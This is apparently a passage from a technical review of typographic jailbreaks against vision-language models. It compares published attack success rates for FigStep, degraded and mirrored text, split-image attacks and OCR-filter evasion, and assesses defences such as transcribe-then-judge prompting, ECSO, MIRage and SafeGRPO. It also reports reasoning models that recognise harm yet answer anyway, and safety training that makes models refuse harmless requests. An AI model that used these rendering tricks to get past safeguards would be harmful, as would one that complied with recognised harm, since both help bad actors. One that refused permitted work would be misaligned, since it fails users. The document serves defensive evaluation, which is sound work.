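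The amount of empty space around the text also differed, since one team used a large fixed canvas and the other cropped each image to its text. Song and colleagues tested whether this mattered by padding the degraded images to the dimensions of the sharp ones. The ASR barely changed, from 67.4% to 69.4% on Qwen3-VL and from 47.1% to 42.1% on Doubao. This also rules out image size as the main reason those models refused sharp text more often. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, however, a larger blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of borderline but harmless prompts by 16 points.

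The role-play wrapper had a much larger effect:

| Form of the request | Doubao, no wrapper | Doubao, wrapper | Qwen3-VL, no wrapper | Qwen3-VL, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.0% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Sharp image | 3.5% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 35.1% |
| Degraded image | 9.2% | 47.1% | 11.7% | 67.4% |

Without the wrapper, degrading the text raised the ASR by only 6 to 9 points. This supports Song and colleagues' conclusion that the weakness exists independently of the wrapper, but the large increases depended on combining the wrapper with degraded text. Balakrishnan's team also used jailbreak prompts, so the presence of a wrapper can't explain the conflict on its own, but the kind of wrapper might. When Claude could read Song's scenario easily, it refused every time. Poor image quality may have hidden the signs of a familiar jailbreak while leaving the request itself readable. Balakrishnan's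 ordinary-language jailbreaks worked on Claude 42.8% of the time even when typed, so hiding their wording would have raised the ASR less.

Safety filters outside the model are another possible explanation. Balakrishnan and colleagues turned the provider's filters off, while Song and colleagues used the companies' official interfaces. A filter that catches clear text but misses degraded text would produce the pattern in Claude's results. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, by Chen and colleagues, reports a different test of Claude in which the provider blocked some kinds of image far more often than others. Filters are a less convincing explanation for the open models, several of which showed the same rise.

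The wrapper seems the most likely explanation, but the published results can't confirm or rule this out. A test would need to render both sets of prompts with each team's method, give them to Claude with the filters off, and separately check whether Claude could read each image.

### Probes that detect harm late

Song and colleagues looked for a cause with the text-trained probes described earlier. The probe for layer $l$ computes

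$$p^{(l)} = \sigma\!\left(w^{(l)} \cdot h^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\right),$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is a hidden state, $w^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability that the text is harmful. A probability above 50% counts as a detection.

The probes detected harm in the shallow layers for sharp images, but only in deeper layers for degraded ones. Song and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that refusal depends mostly on shallow layers. On this account, the model uses its early layers to work out the degraded words, and represents the request as harmful only after the point at which it would normally refuse. They call this "cognitive overload".

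The delay may be real but not the reason the models comply. If poor image quality lowered every probe score by 3, for harmful and harmless text alike, a harmful request that scored 2 would drop to −1, and the probe's estimate of the probability that it is harmful would fall from 88% to 27%. The probe would miss the request, even though harmful and harmless images were still just as far apart in the hidden states. Probing harmless text at the same image quality would show whether this happened, but the paper describes only harmful images in this test.

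The paper is also unclear about which hidden state the probes used. The method section defines it as the state at the last token of the model's response. If that is right, some of the difference between sharp and degraded images may come from the replies, because the model refuses the sharp images and answers the degraded ones. Probing the last token of the input would avoid this problem. Researchers could test the explanation by adding the missing harm signal to the shallow layers and checking whether the model starts refusing degraded text.

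If the explanation is correct, training only on sharp images would be a poor choice, because the model could learn to refuse using signals that arrive too late when the input is a blurred screenshot or photograph.

### Layout

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* has the most careful evidence on layout. Chen and colleagues put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, into FigStep's format and gave them to five models. GPT-4o-mini checked each reply for a refusal and rated how specific and convincing it was. A reply counted as a successful jailbreak if the ratings averaged at least 3 out of 5. They then shrank the text and surrounded it with unrelated photographs, without changing the words.

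| Model | FigStep ASR | Change with surrounding photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | +3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | +1 point |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29% | +34 points |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 73% | +16 points |

GPT-4o refused in every layout, and its highest score on the original layout was 0.011 out of 1, well below the threshold. The layout mattered most for Gemma and GLM, which already answered many of the requests. A refusal that works reliably in one layout may therefore hold fairly well in others, although three models near the bottom of the scale are weak evidence for a general rule.

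For Gemma, the team broke the change into steps and averaged three replies per request:

| Step | Change in ASR | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the text | +1.2 points | Detail and compressibility of the image |
| Add padding around it | +9.5 points | Number of regions and compressibility |
| Replace the padding with photographs | +7.0 points | Detail, compressibility and source of the content |

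The change at the first step could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.36$), but the changes at the other two clearly were not ($p < 0.001$). Each step changes several properties of the image, so Chen and colleagues don't attribute the increases to any one of them. In a related test with a grid of pictures and text tiles, they varied only the number of distinct pictures. Gemma's ASR was 46.0% with one picture, 46.0% with three and 45.4% with nine, so visual variety alone doesn't seem to raise ASR. Two other grids, which differed in padding and borders, had ASRs of 60% and 41%.

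Gemma's total change also differs between runs. The three steps add up to 17.7 points, compared with 34 when the team collected one reply per request. Averaging more replies should reduce noise without changing the expected value, yet 17.7 is below the single-reply result's confidence interval of 28 to 40 points. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as how the team combined the scores. The size of the layout effect on Gemma is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two.

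The judge adds further uncertainty. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, and its results typically differed from another judge's by about 10 points, roughly the size of the padding effect. This matters less when the same judge scores both layouts being compared, unless it makes different mistakes on the replies to each.

Text size had the opposite effect on GLM. Its attack success rate fell from 73.5% to 50.2% when the team shrank the text and rose to 80.8% when they added padding. However, the paper's list of differences gives a 5-point increase for shrinking the text, which contradicts its own totals, so this result needs checking.

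Disguising the text is a much bigger threat to refusal than adding photographs around the edge. The same study includes MML, an attack that transforms the text in the image, for example by mirroring it, and adds typed directions for recovering it. GPT-4o answered 81% of the mirrored requests, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90%, and Claude answered 2%. MML changes the typed instruction as well as the image, so these results don't isolate the effect of rendering. Still, GPT-4o's perfect record on FigStep didn't extend to text it had to decode first.

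### Other scripts

Song and colleagues repeated part of their test with harmful prompts in Chinese. On sharp images, the attack success rate was 16.7% for Doubao, 18.0% for GPT-4.1 and 18.3% for Qwen3-VL. On degraded images, it was at least 21 percentage points higher for all three. So the effect of image quality isn't limited to English or the Latin alphabet.

The test is weaker evidence on whether refusal itself carries over to Chinese. GPT-4.1 answered 18.0% of the sharp Chinese images and only 2.1% of the sharp English ones. But the paper doesn't say whether the Chinese prompts were translations of the English ones, and it has no results for typed Chinese prompts to compare with those for the images. Two of the models come from Chinese companies, so Chinese is also a poor stand-in for an unfamiliar script.

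*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* covers less common languages, and its typographic test places translated text over a generated picture. With English text, the open multilingual models PALO and PARROT gave unsafe replies up to 35% and up to 39% of the time, respectively. With Bengali, Hindi or Urdu text, PALO's rate was between 0% and 4%.

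The refusal rates for these scripts were also close to zero. The apparent safety came from PALO missing the harmful text, so it neither answered the requests nor declined them. In the earlier formula, $r$ was close to zero, so the test provides almost no information about $a$.

A developer could easily turn this into a real failure by training the model to read Bengali. That would raise $r$, and the ASR would rise with it unless the refusal learned from English also applied to Bengali images. Developers who train text recognition in new languages should therefore also test safety in those languages, using typed requests as well as images. If the model answers the typed Bengali version too, the problem is the language rather than the image.

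### A held-out protocol

A direct test would start with the balanced families of typed and rendered requests described earlier. The developer would keep some families and some renderings out of training, and use only the held-out families for the main comparison.

Test images should differ from the training images in one respect at a time. A developer might train on Latin text in ten fonts and two layouts, then test five new fonts in a familiar layout, a new layout in a familiar font, a new script, and lower image quality. If the only test were a blurred Hindi poster, a failure would not show whether the script, the layout or the blur was responsible. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* states next to each test set how it relates to the training data, a practice worth copying.

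Testing whether refusal holds for new fonts and layouts requires keeping several whole fonts and several whole layouts out of training, not just individual images. If the attack success rates on five held-out fonts are 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 31%, the 9% average matches none of them, and an attacker would use the font with the 31% rate. With more requests per font, each rate would be more precise, but we would still learn little about a sixth font.

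Here are invented results for unseen harmful requests:

| Form of the request | ASR before training | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 10% | 8% |
| Typed, with a blank image | 9% | 7% |
| Rendered, font from the training data | 60% | 5% |
| Rendered, held-out font | 50% | 30% |

Training lowered the attack success rate by 55 points for the familiar font and 20 for the held-out one, so about 36% of the improvement transferred. The final rate of 30% alone doesn't show that the two fonts started from different levels. The blank control image should have the same size and background as the rendered one, because *The Uncontrolled Variable* found that changing a blank image from white to black raised one model's refusals of harmless borderline prompts by 22 points. Ding and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning can make models respond more cautiously to blank images, so this control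 needs to run both before and after training.

The tester also has to measure reading separately. One way is to have the model transcribe harmless text of similar length in each rendering, so that a refusal to transcribe isn't mistaken for an inability to read. If the model can read only 80% of the images in the held-out font, its ASR of 30% means that it answers about 37.5% of the requests it can read. The tester should label each reply to a harmful request as answered, refused or misread, as in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*.

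The test also needs matched harmless requests in every held-out font, to catch a model that refuses any unusual-looking text. The tester should collect several replies to each request and judge them without showing the judge how the request was rendered. All conditions should be run in the same period, because hosted models can vary between runs.

To learn what kind of data helps, the developer would train at least three versions of the same model on equal numbers of refusal examples: one with typed requests only, one that includes images of requests in a single rendering, and one that includes images in many renderings. If the third does no better than the second on held-out fonts, variety isn't worth the effort. If it does better on new fonts but not on new scripts, the developer knows to collect renderings in more scripts next.

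## Training models to transcribe embedded text before judging it

In the approach called transcribe-then-judge here, a model writes out the words in an image before deciding whether to answer. It has to handle an unusual font only while transcribing, because after that it works with ordinary text. This means that only the model's reading, not its refusal, has to generalise to new renderings. Most of the direct evidence comes from prompting models that are already trained. The closest training methods teach a model to describe an image and reason about safety before it replies.

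### Transcript, verdict and reply

Let $I$ be the image, $T$ the transcript, $S$ the safety verdict and $R$ the reply. Song and colleagues write the procedure as

$$P(R, S, T \mid I) = P(T \mid I)\; P(S \mid T)\; P(R \mid S, T).$$

The first factor is the probability of a particular transcript given the image, the second is the probability of a verdict given that transcript, and the third is the probability of a reply given both. Only the first depends on the image. The model therefore judges the request as ordinary text tokens, the form developers have used for most of their refusal training.

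Take the earlier example of a request for a phishing email and its harmless twin, a request for a notice about phishing, both shown as images in the same font and layout. The percentages are invented:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Asks for a phishing email | Asks for a notice about phishing |
| Transcript is correct | 95% | 95% |
| Correct verdict, given a correct transcript | 97% (harmful) | 98% (harmless) |
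| Correct reply, given a correct verdict | 98% (refuses) | 99% (answers) |
| All three steps succeed | 90.3% | 92.2% |

When a request is harmful, the model misreads the image 5.0% of the time, misjudges a correct transcript 2.9% of the time, and answers despite a correct verdict 1.8% of the time. Better text recognition would fix only the misreadings.

The equation is also a simplification. A model that writes all three parts in one reply can still attend to the image throughout, so the exact second and third factors are $P(S \mid T, I)$ and $P(R \mid S, T, I)$. These factors stop depending on the image only if the model ignores it or a program removes it after transcription.

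Transcribing also can't make a model stricter than it already is with typed text. In the FigStep ablation, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 60% of the completion tasks when they were typed, so it would still answer many of them even if it transcribed them perfectly.

Replacing images with text makes some models less safe. Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Safety*, replaced the images in MM-SafetyBench with captions written by a larger model. This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for six of eight models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B (from 66.5% to 48.2%). But for Llama 3.2 Vision, the rate rose from 38.5% to 58.5% on MM-SafetyBench and from 5.7% to 44.3% on JailBreakV. Llama may have missed some of the harmful content in the original images, which the captions then spelled out.

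### Imposing the steps with a prompt

Song and colleagues tested the three steps without training, by prompting models to transcribe the image exactly, assess the transcript for harm, and then answer or refuse. Qwen3-VL was most vulnerable to low-resolution images of role-play requests, although it could still read most of the text. On 770 of these requests, the prompt reduced its ASR from 67.4% to 4%. On sharp images with adversarial lettering, Doubao's ASR fell from 3.8% to 1.0%.

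The team also tested Qwen3-VL, Doubao and GPT-4.1 on 300 harmless document tasks. No model refused any of them, so the true refusal rate on tasks like these is probably below about 1%. The structured prompt brought the answers closer to the reference answers, raising GPT-4.1's similarity score from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, these were ordinary reading tasks, so the results are little evidence of how the models handle harmless requests that contain dangerous-sounding words.

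The main drawback is that outputs were 102% longer on average. A developer could hide the transcript from the user, but the model would still have to generate it.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from transcribing. The baseline prompt asked the model only to answer the question in the image, while the structured prompt explicitly asked for a safety assessment. A prompt that asked for the assessment without a transcript would separate the two effects. Ding and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen2-VL-7B, but on harmful combinations of two pictures instead of text. Telling the model to assess safety first lowered its ASR from 90.0% to 70.6%, while telling it to think step by step raised the ASR to 95.9%. So a safety reminder can help, but in that test it helped much less than Song's full procedure.

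GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 and Qwen3-VL followed the three-step prompt every time in Song's tests. Song and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee the same result under other prompts. Training could teach models to follow the steps without depending on the prompt.

### Answering again without the image

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces ECSO, which lets a model answer normally and then asks it whether its answer is harmful. If the model says yes, it writes a caption of the image with the user's question in mind and answers again from the caption alone. The method relies on models being better at recognising harmful answers than at avoiding them. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 of its own replies.

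The team tested ECSO on the eight MM-SafetyBench scenarios in which language models usually behave safely. ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless replies from 48.1% to 90.3% when the image showed the harmful key phrase as text. (The paper prints 31.7% as the starting average, but its eight scenario figures average 48.1%, which matches its reported gain of 42.2 points.) For typed questions, the share was 81.9%. ECSO probably did better because its final prompt also asks for a harmless and ethical answer.

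On harmful typed questions paired with innocent pictures, the model gave harmless replies 91.8% of the time when it was given only the caption and 85.6% when it was also given the image. The drop was larger on MM-SafetyBench images that combined a picture with a rendered phrase. Transcribing the text while the image is still in the model's input may therefore restore only part of the model's safety.

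ECSO rarely interfered with ordinary questions. LLaVA wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of its answers on three general benchmarks, and the worst of the five models flagged 4.6% on one of them. A false alarm leads to a second answer instead of a refusal, so it has little effect on scores. LLaVA scored 30.6 on MM-Vet with ECSO, compared with 30.5 without it and 30.0 if it refused whenever it raised an alarm.

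Gou and colleagues used ECSO's image-to-text step to produce training data. They kept VLGuard's images and questions but replaced its reference replies with ones from ECSO, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on this data and helpfulness data. On MM-SafetyBench, the fine-tuned model was safer than one trained on VLGuard's original replies, but in most scenarios it was less safe than the original model running ECSO.

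However, the team discarded the captions, verdicts and first answers before training. The fine-tuned model learned to produce the final reply directly from the image, so it never learned to transcribe. It avoids the extra steps when in use, but its verdict again depends on how it represents the image.

### Training on descriptions and safety reasoning

Ding and colleagues kept the intermediate reasoning in their training data. Their MIS dataset has about 4,000 training examples, each with two synthetic pictures and a typed question that links them. A larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, wrote replies that identify what the pictures show, then explain the risk, then give a safe response. The team added 500 ordinary examples and called the fine-tuning method MIRage.

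MIS teaches a model to describe objects, not to transcribe text, and its construction has no step that renders a request as an image. The FigStep results are therefore evidence of transfer, as they were for VLGuard. This table compares versions of InternVL2.5-8B:

| Training | FigStep ASR | Safe replies on SIUO | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 24.9% | 5.7% | 60.5 |
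| Typed refusals | 30.6% | 20.6% | 26.7% | 58.5 |
| VLGuard, replies rewritten with reasons | 0.6% | 64.2% | Not reported | 58.5 |
| MIRage | 0.6% | 71.3% | 20.3% | 61.3 |

MIRage did best on SIUO, where the pictures and questions are risky only in combination. It raised the rate of needless refusals on MOSSBench to 20.3%, more than three times the original rate, while VLGuard raised it to 87.3%.

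The reasoning made no visible difference on FigStep because the original VLGuard replies had already brought the ASR to zero. MSSBench, which matches safe situations with unsafe ones, provides better evidence for reasoning. The MIRage model was cautious in 40.0% of unsafe situations and 12.3% of safe ones, a difference of 27.7 points. When the team rewrote the same training replies to begin with an apology, the figures rose to 72.7% and 56.3%, and the difference shrank to 16.3 points. The apology thus made the model more cautious in both kinds of situation and worse at telling them apart.

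With the longer training replies, the model's average time per request fell from 6.2 to 4.2 seconds on the harder half of Ding's two-picture test, but rose from 3.6 to 4.2 seconds on safe MSSBench requests.

Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a model that writes out its reasoning before every answer. They added reasoning to the existing safety data to match the model's usual format. FigStep's ASR fell from 11.0% to 8.6% with typed refusals, to 5.4% with VLGuard and to 4.8% with the rewritten VLGuard replies. MiMo-VL started out much safer than InternVL, but the data that nearly eliminated InternVL's failures removed only about half of MiMo-VL's. Training on VLGuard also lowered MiMo-VL's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, from 61.3 to 43.6, while the rewritten version lowered it to 57.7.

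### When reasoning ends in an answer

Reasoning before answering doesn't make a model safe by default. Lou and colleagues compared seven reasoning models with the models they were built from. All seven answered more FigStep requests than their predecessors, by 0.8 to 29 percentage points (8.6 on average). The largest rise was from 55.8% for Llama 3.2 Vision to 84.8% for LLaVA-CoT, which is built on it. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, another reasoning model, answered 73% of FigStep requests in the layout study described earlier.

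Some of the increase may come from the extra fine-tuning, which can make a model refuse less often even when it doesn't involve reasoning. The rates also depend on the test. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 53.6% for LLaVA-CoT on FigStep, ranging from 14% to 90% across topics.

Lou and colleagues then judged the reasoning and the final answer separately. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for four models:

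| Model | Unsafe answers after safe reasoning | Unsafe answers after unsafe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 68% | 75% |
| QVQ-Preview | 65% | 85% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 77% | 90% |
| Skywork-R1V | 80% | 91% |

Unsafe answers were somewhat less likely after safe reasoning, but most answers that followed safe reasoning were still unsafe. Reasoning counted as safe if it contained nothing harmful, so this doesn't show that the models usually recognised the harm and ignored it. Lou and colleagues found that some models hadn't thought about the request in any depth. A developer who monitors only the reasoning would miss these unsafe answers.

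In other cases, the model recognised the harm but answered anyway. It described the request as fictional, educational or hypothetical, sometimes calling it illegal in the same reply, and then provided the content. This is a failure of $P(R \mid S, T)$ in the three-step equation, and a better transcript wouldn't prevent it.

To teach models better reasoning, Lou and colleagues built a training set, TiS, from selected VLGuard and SPA-VL examples. They turned each image into a written description, had the text-only reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 work through the safety question, and filtered the results. They chose a text-only model partly because multimodal reasoning models were prone to unsafe replies. The examples teach a vision-language model to reason about a picture as a text model reasons about its description. Lou and colleagues report that fine-tuning on TiS improved safety on several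 benchmarks.

### Rewarding both the verdict and the reply

No published study seems to have trained a model to copy out a rendered request word for word, judge the transcript and then reply. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning could do it, with all three parts in the target:

$$-\log p_\theta(T \mid I) - \log p_\theta(S \mid T, I) - \log p_\theta(R \mid S, T, I).$$

One difficulty is that the verdict is short. If the transcript has 60 tokens, the verdict has one and the reply has 40, the verdict contributes only one of the 101 terms in the loss, so the developer might have to give it extra weight.

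Reinforcement learning can set that weight directly. In *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the study that found a 95% refusal rate on MOSSBench after VLGuard training, Qwen3-VL-Thinking models first caption the image, then give separate verdicts on the image, the typed text and the combination, and finally answer or refuse. This is looser than transcription because a caption needn't contain every word in the image.

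SafeGRPO's training data has about 3,000 image-instruction pairs with verdicts from GPT-5. Most come from VLGuard and SPA-VL, but the developers also rendered 300 examples from BeaverTails, a text safety dataset, as images. This makes SafeGRPO one of the few methods deliberately trained on images of text, though its developers don't describe pairing each image with its typed version.

For each training prompt, the model writes eight replies, and a set of rules scores them. A reply in the wrong format gets zero. Otherwise the reward is

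$$0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}}.$$

$R_{\text{tag}}$ is zero if the verdict on the combination is wrong. If it is right, $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two verdicts that is also right. $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 only if the combined verdict is right and the model acts on it by refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. Training then makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the average for its group, using the advantage

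$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reply's reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Here is how it would treat four invented replies to a harmful rendered request with a neutral typed instruction:

| Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts right, refuses | 1.000 | +1.04 |
| Calls the image safe but the combination unsafe, refuses | 0.875 | +0.72 |
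| All verdicts right, answers anyway | 0.500 | −0.24 |
| Calls the combination safe, answers | 0.000 | −1.53 |

Training discourages the third reply, which shows the failure that Lou and colleagues describe. But a reply's advantage depends on the other replies in its group. If they had all missed the harm, the third reply would have a positive advantage, so early training could briefly encourage a correct verdict followed by a harmful answer.

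Rong and colleagues compared SafeGRPO with three other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They report FigStep results as an average safety score out of 100, which can't be converted to an attack success rate.

| Method | FigStep safety score | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 21.0% | 78.0 |
| VLGuard | 97.3 | 95.0% | 16.9 |
| ECSO, no training | 92.4 | 26.3% | 78.0 |
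| TiS | 98.3 | 64.0% | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.6 | 20.0% | 78.8 |

If each of the 500 FigStep requests got one reply, SafeGRPO lost only 22 of 5,000 possible points, so at most two replies could have received the worst score. The results on harmless requests are more impressive, since the model became safer without refusing them more often. This is possible because a model loses half of the reward if it correctly judges a request harmless but still refuses it, and all of the reward if it wrongly calls the request harmful.

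The comparison favours SafeGRPO in some ways. Training on VLGuard's short replies led a reasoning model to abandon its usual format, and Rong and colleagues attribute part of its collapse in general ability to answers in the wrong form. SafeGRPO's training data also included 300 images of text, while the other methods had no such examples added. The team didn't report results without these images, so it isn't clear whether results on FigStep improved because of the reasoning, the rendered examples or both. An ablation did show that the verdict and behaviour rewards worked better together than either did alone.

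*SaFeR-VLM* (2025) also applies reinforcement learning to safety reasoning, training on replies in which the model reflects on and corrects its answer. Like SafeGRPO, it trains the model to reason about safety in general rather than to transcribe text exactly.

### Misread words

The effect of a transcription error depends on whether the model can still see the image when it answers. Suppose the model garbles the harmful words and judges the transcript harmless. If it can still see the image, it may read the original request there and answer it. If a program has removed the image, the model can respond only to the garbled text, so its reply is likely to be useless rather than harmful. Removing the image is therefore safer, but it makes the model worse at handling harmless requests that depend on a chart, a photograph or the position of words on a form.

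Older models may be unable to transcribe the text at all. When Ren and colleagues asked LLaVA to read FigStep-style images, it often responded with a refusal to reveal someone's identity, although the images showed no person. Fine-tuning such a model to judge whether embedded text is harmful would achieve little until it could read that text.

A separate text recogniser can be less accurate than the vision-language model itself. On Song's low-resolution images, PaddleOCR transcribed 67.7% of the characters correctly, less than the tested models. A judge that relied on its transcripts might miss a request that the vision-language model could still read. *DefenSee* (2025) reduces this risk by combining text recognition with GPT-4o's descriptions of processed versions of the image, including regions that a model tends to neglect.

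### Requests split between the image and the typed text

Song's equation leaves out the user's typed text because, in that experiment, the whole request was in the image. In general, the verdict should also depend on the typed text $Q$, so the second factor becomes $P(S \mid T, Q, I)$. *UniSAFE* (2026) includes a task that tests this by splitting a harmful instruction between the image and the typed prompt. A judge that saw only the transcript might find nothing harmful in it.

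The same judge would also refuse harmless requests, because only $Q$ distinguishes a user who asks for the date of a news report about a bombing from one who asks how to repeat the attack.

ECSO uses the typed question, but only if the model first detects that its own answer is harmful. Models often failed to do this on Ding's two-picture requests. On the easier half of the test, InternVL2.5-8B's attack success rate was 81.5% with ECSO and 80.1% without it. MIRage reduced the rate to 0.2%, but MIRage's training data came from the same pipeline as the test.

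SafeGRPO's separate verdicts suit split requests better, because the reward depends mainly on the combined verdict. On SIUO, training raised the 8B model's safety score from 86.5 to 94.3. SIUO's examples pair pictures with typed text, so they test the combined verdict but not the transcript. A harder test would split a single request in two, render either half as an image, and include harmless requests split the same way.

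## How deployed assistants' answers to FigStep changed, 2023 to 2026

In the first published test, OpenAI's GPT-4V answered about a third of the FigStep requests. In October 2026, GPT-4o answered none of 313. Training may account for much of this fall, but outside researchers don't know how companies train their commercial assistants. The tests also used different questions, judges and numbers of tries, and a hosted assistant has filters around the model that can block a request or a reply.

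### OpenAI's precautions before FigStep

OpenAI knew about the problem when it released GPT-4V. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, published in September 2023, two months before the FigStep paper, describes jailbreaks that put written instructions into screenshots, where a search of the typed text can't find them. To measure the risk, OpenAI turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. It also tested GPT-4V on screenshots from a text refusal dataset and reached its internal target of a 100% refusal rate.

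That figure is for the model and a separate "refusal system" together. For images with overlaid text, OpenAI ran a text recogniser and calculated moderation scores for the words it found. This form of transcribe-then-judge happens outside the model.

OpenAI also added multimodal examples to GPT-4V's safety training. It started with typed requests for illicit help, had GPT-4 pick out the two most harmful short phrases in each, and replaced each phrase with a picture from the web. For instance, a photograph of a knife could replace "kill". People then removed the poor examples. After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in an internal test. The pictures showed things rather than written words, and the card describes no training on requests shown as images of text.

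The 100% result may also come from an easier test than FigStep. If the screenshots showed plain requests, they resembled the plain questions rendered as images in the FigStep ablation. Three open models with no filter answered those questions only 0% to 26% of the time.

### The first FigStep results on GPT-4V and GPT-4o

Gong and colleagues tested FigStep on GPT-4V and later added GPT-4o. They also tried two variants, one that makes the text harder for text-recognition software to detect and one that splits the harmful phrase across several images.

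| Form of the request | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 18% | 28% |
| FigStep | 34% | 48% |
| FigStep, harder for a recogniser to detect | 52% | 56% |
| Split across several images | 70% | 62% |

The split-image test used 50 questions with five tries each. The other percentages are also even numbers, which suggests the same 50 questions, but GPT-4V got ten tries per question on FigStep. An answer on any try counted as a success, so 34% would mean GPT-4V answered 17 questions at least once. Its single-try rate could be anywhere from 3.4%, if it answered each of those questions only once in ten tries, to 34%, if it answered them every time. A later test with one try per question could therefore produce a much lower figure even if the assistant had not changed.

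Gong and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's relatively low attack success rate to OpenAI's text-recognition filter. Results from the variant that is harder to detect support this explanation. On three open models without a filter, the variant lowered the success rate by 4 to 12 points, according to an automatic judge, but it raised the rate by 18 points on GPT-4V and by 8 on GPT-4o. One would expect this pattern if a filter was reading the images and the variant got past it.

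The filter probably wasn't GPT-4V's only protection, though. When the team built a similar filter from public tools, the recogniser detected the text in 89% of FigStep images, but OpenAI's public moderation service flagged only 30% of the extracted text as harmful. If GPT-4V's filter had blocked 30% of the requests and the model had answered the rest as often as the open models did (82.5% on average), the ASR would have been about 58%, well above the measured 34%. OpenAI's internal filter may have been stricter than its public service, but GPT-4V itself probably also refused some of the requests.

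The 36-point increase on GPT-4V with split images doesn't measure the filter's contribution by itself. Splitting should defeat a filter that checks images one at a time, because no single image contains the whole harmful phrase. But the typed instruction also changes, and the model has to put the phrase back together.

### Retests in 2024

In *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (April 2024), Chen, Han and colleagues tested FigStep on gpt-4-vision-preview with 1,445 harmful questions from several sources, including FigStep's own set. With Llama Guard as the judge, the attack success rate was 0.07%, or one harmful reply. When they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the rate was 8.73%.

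Llama Guard also gave low figures for open models, with 25.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 16.4% for CogVLM. Gong's human graders, who allowed five tries, had given them 84% and 87%. GPT-4V was clearly safer than the open models when Llama Guard judged them all, but its apparent fall from 34% to 0.07% in a few months is weak evidence that GPT-4V had changed.

*Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, June 2024) provides a better comparison because it used the official FigStep images. The researchers sent these to GPT-4V and GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, and four judges assessed the replies. The table shows averages calculated from the paper's results for each of FigStep's ten topics.

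| Judge | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 25.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama Guard | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| ChatGPT | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o, same questions typed | 14.6% | 16.2% |

For the same GPT-4o replies, the attack success rate ranges from 6.6% to 49.6% depending on the judge. Ying and colleagues rely mainly on the GPT-4o judge because it receives the request as well as the reply. However, its instructions are to pass only replies that are both related to the request and free of unsafe content, so it could wrongly count a harmless but irrelevant reply as a successful attack.

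By this judge, the refusal gap was −7 points for GPT-4V and +8 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average also conceals large changes in opposite directions:

| Topic | GPT-4o, typed | GPT-4o, FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 14% | 48% |
| Fraud | 12% | 48% |
| Illegal activity | 48% | 22% |
| Sexual content | 46% | 22% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that FigStep was largely ineffective against both models, which is hard to accept for GPT-4o because nearly half of the malware and fraud attacks worked. The ASR for typed questions about illegal activity is also surprisingly high. GPT-4o's ASR was 5.9% on a different set of typed questions about illegal activity, using the same judge.

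The team suspects that OpenAI had added a defence that recognises the wording of FigStep's standard typed instruction. Their evidence is circumstantial. FigStep lowered the attack success rate on some topics, and widely circulated text jailbreaks never worked on either model, even though the plain harmful questions sometimes did. A tester could check for such a defence by rewording the typed instruction while keeping the images the same.

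### The October 2026 figures

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen et al.) reports a FigStep attack success rate of 0.00 for GPT-4o and 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with one reply to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests. GPT-4o answered 1.3% of the same requests when they were typed without an image, so its refusal gap was slightly negative.

Zero successes in 313 tries doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If GPT-4o answers each request with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no answers at all is $(1-p)^{313}$. This is 5% when

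$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/313} \approx 0.95\%.$$

An assistant that truly answers almost 1% of such requests would therefore answer none in the test about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would answer about 950 of every 100,000 requests, and a user who tried each request five times would get an answer to 4.7% of them.

The paper gives this result a 95% confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.00, calculated by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed replies. The new samples can't contain any harmful replies if the observed replies contain none, so the interval would have zero width even after ten requests. Claude's 0.01 is rounded and corresponds to two, three or four harmful replies, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.02.

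Here is the record for the standard FigStep attack:

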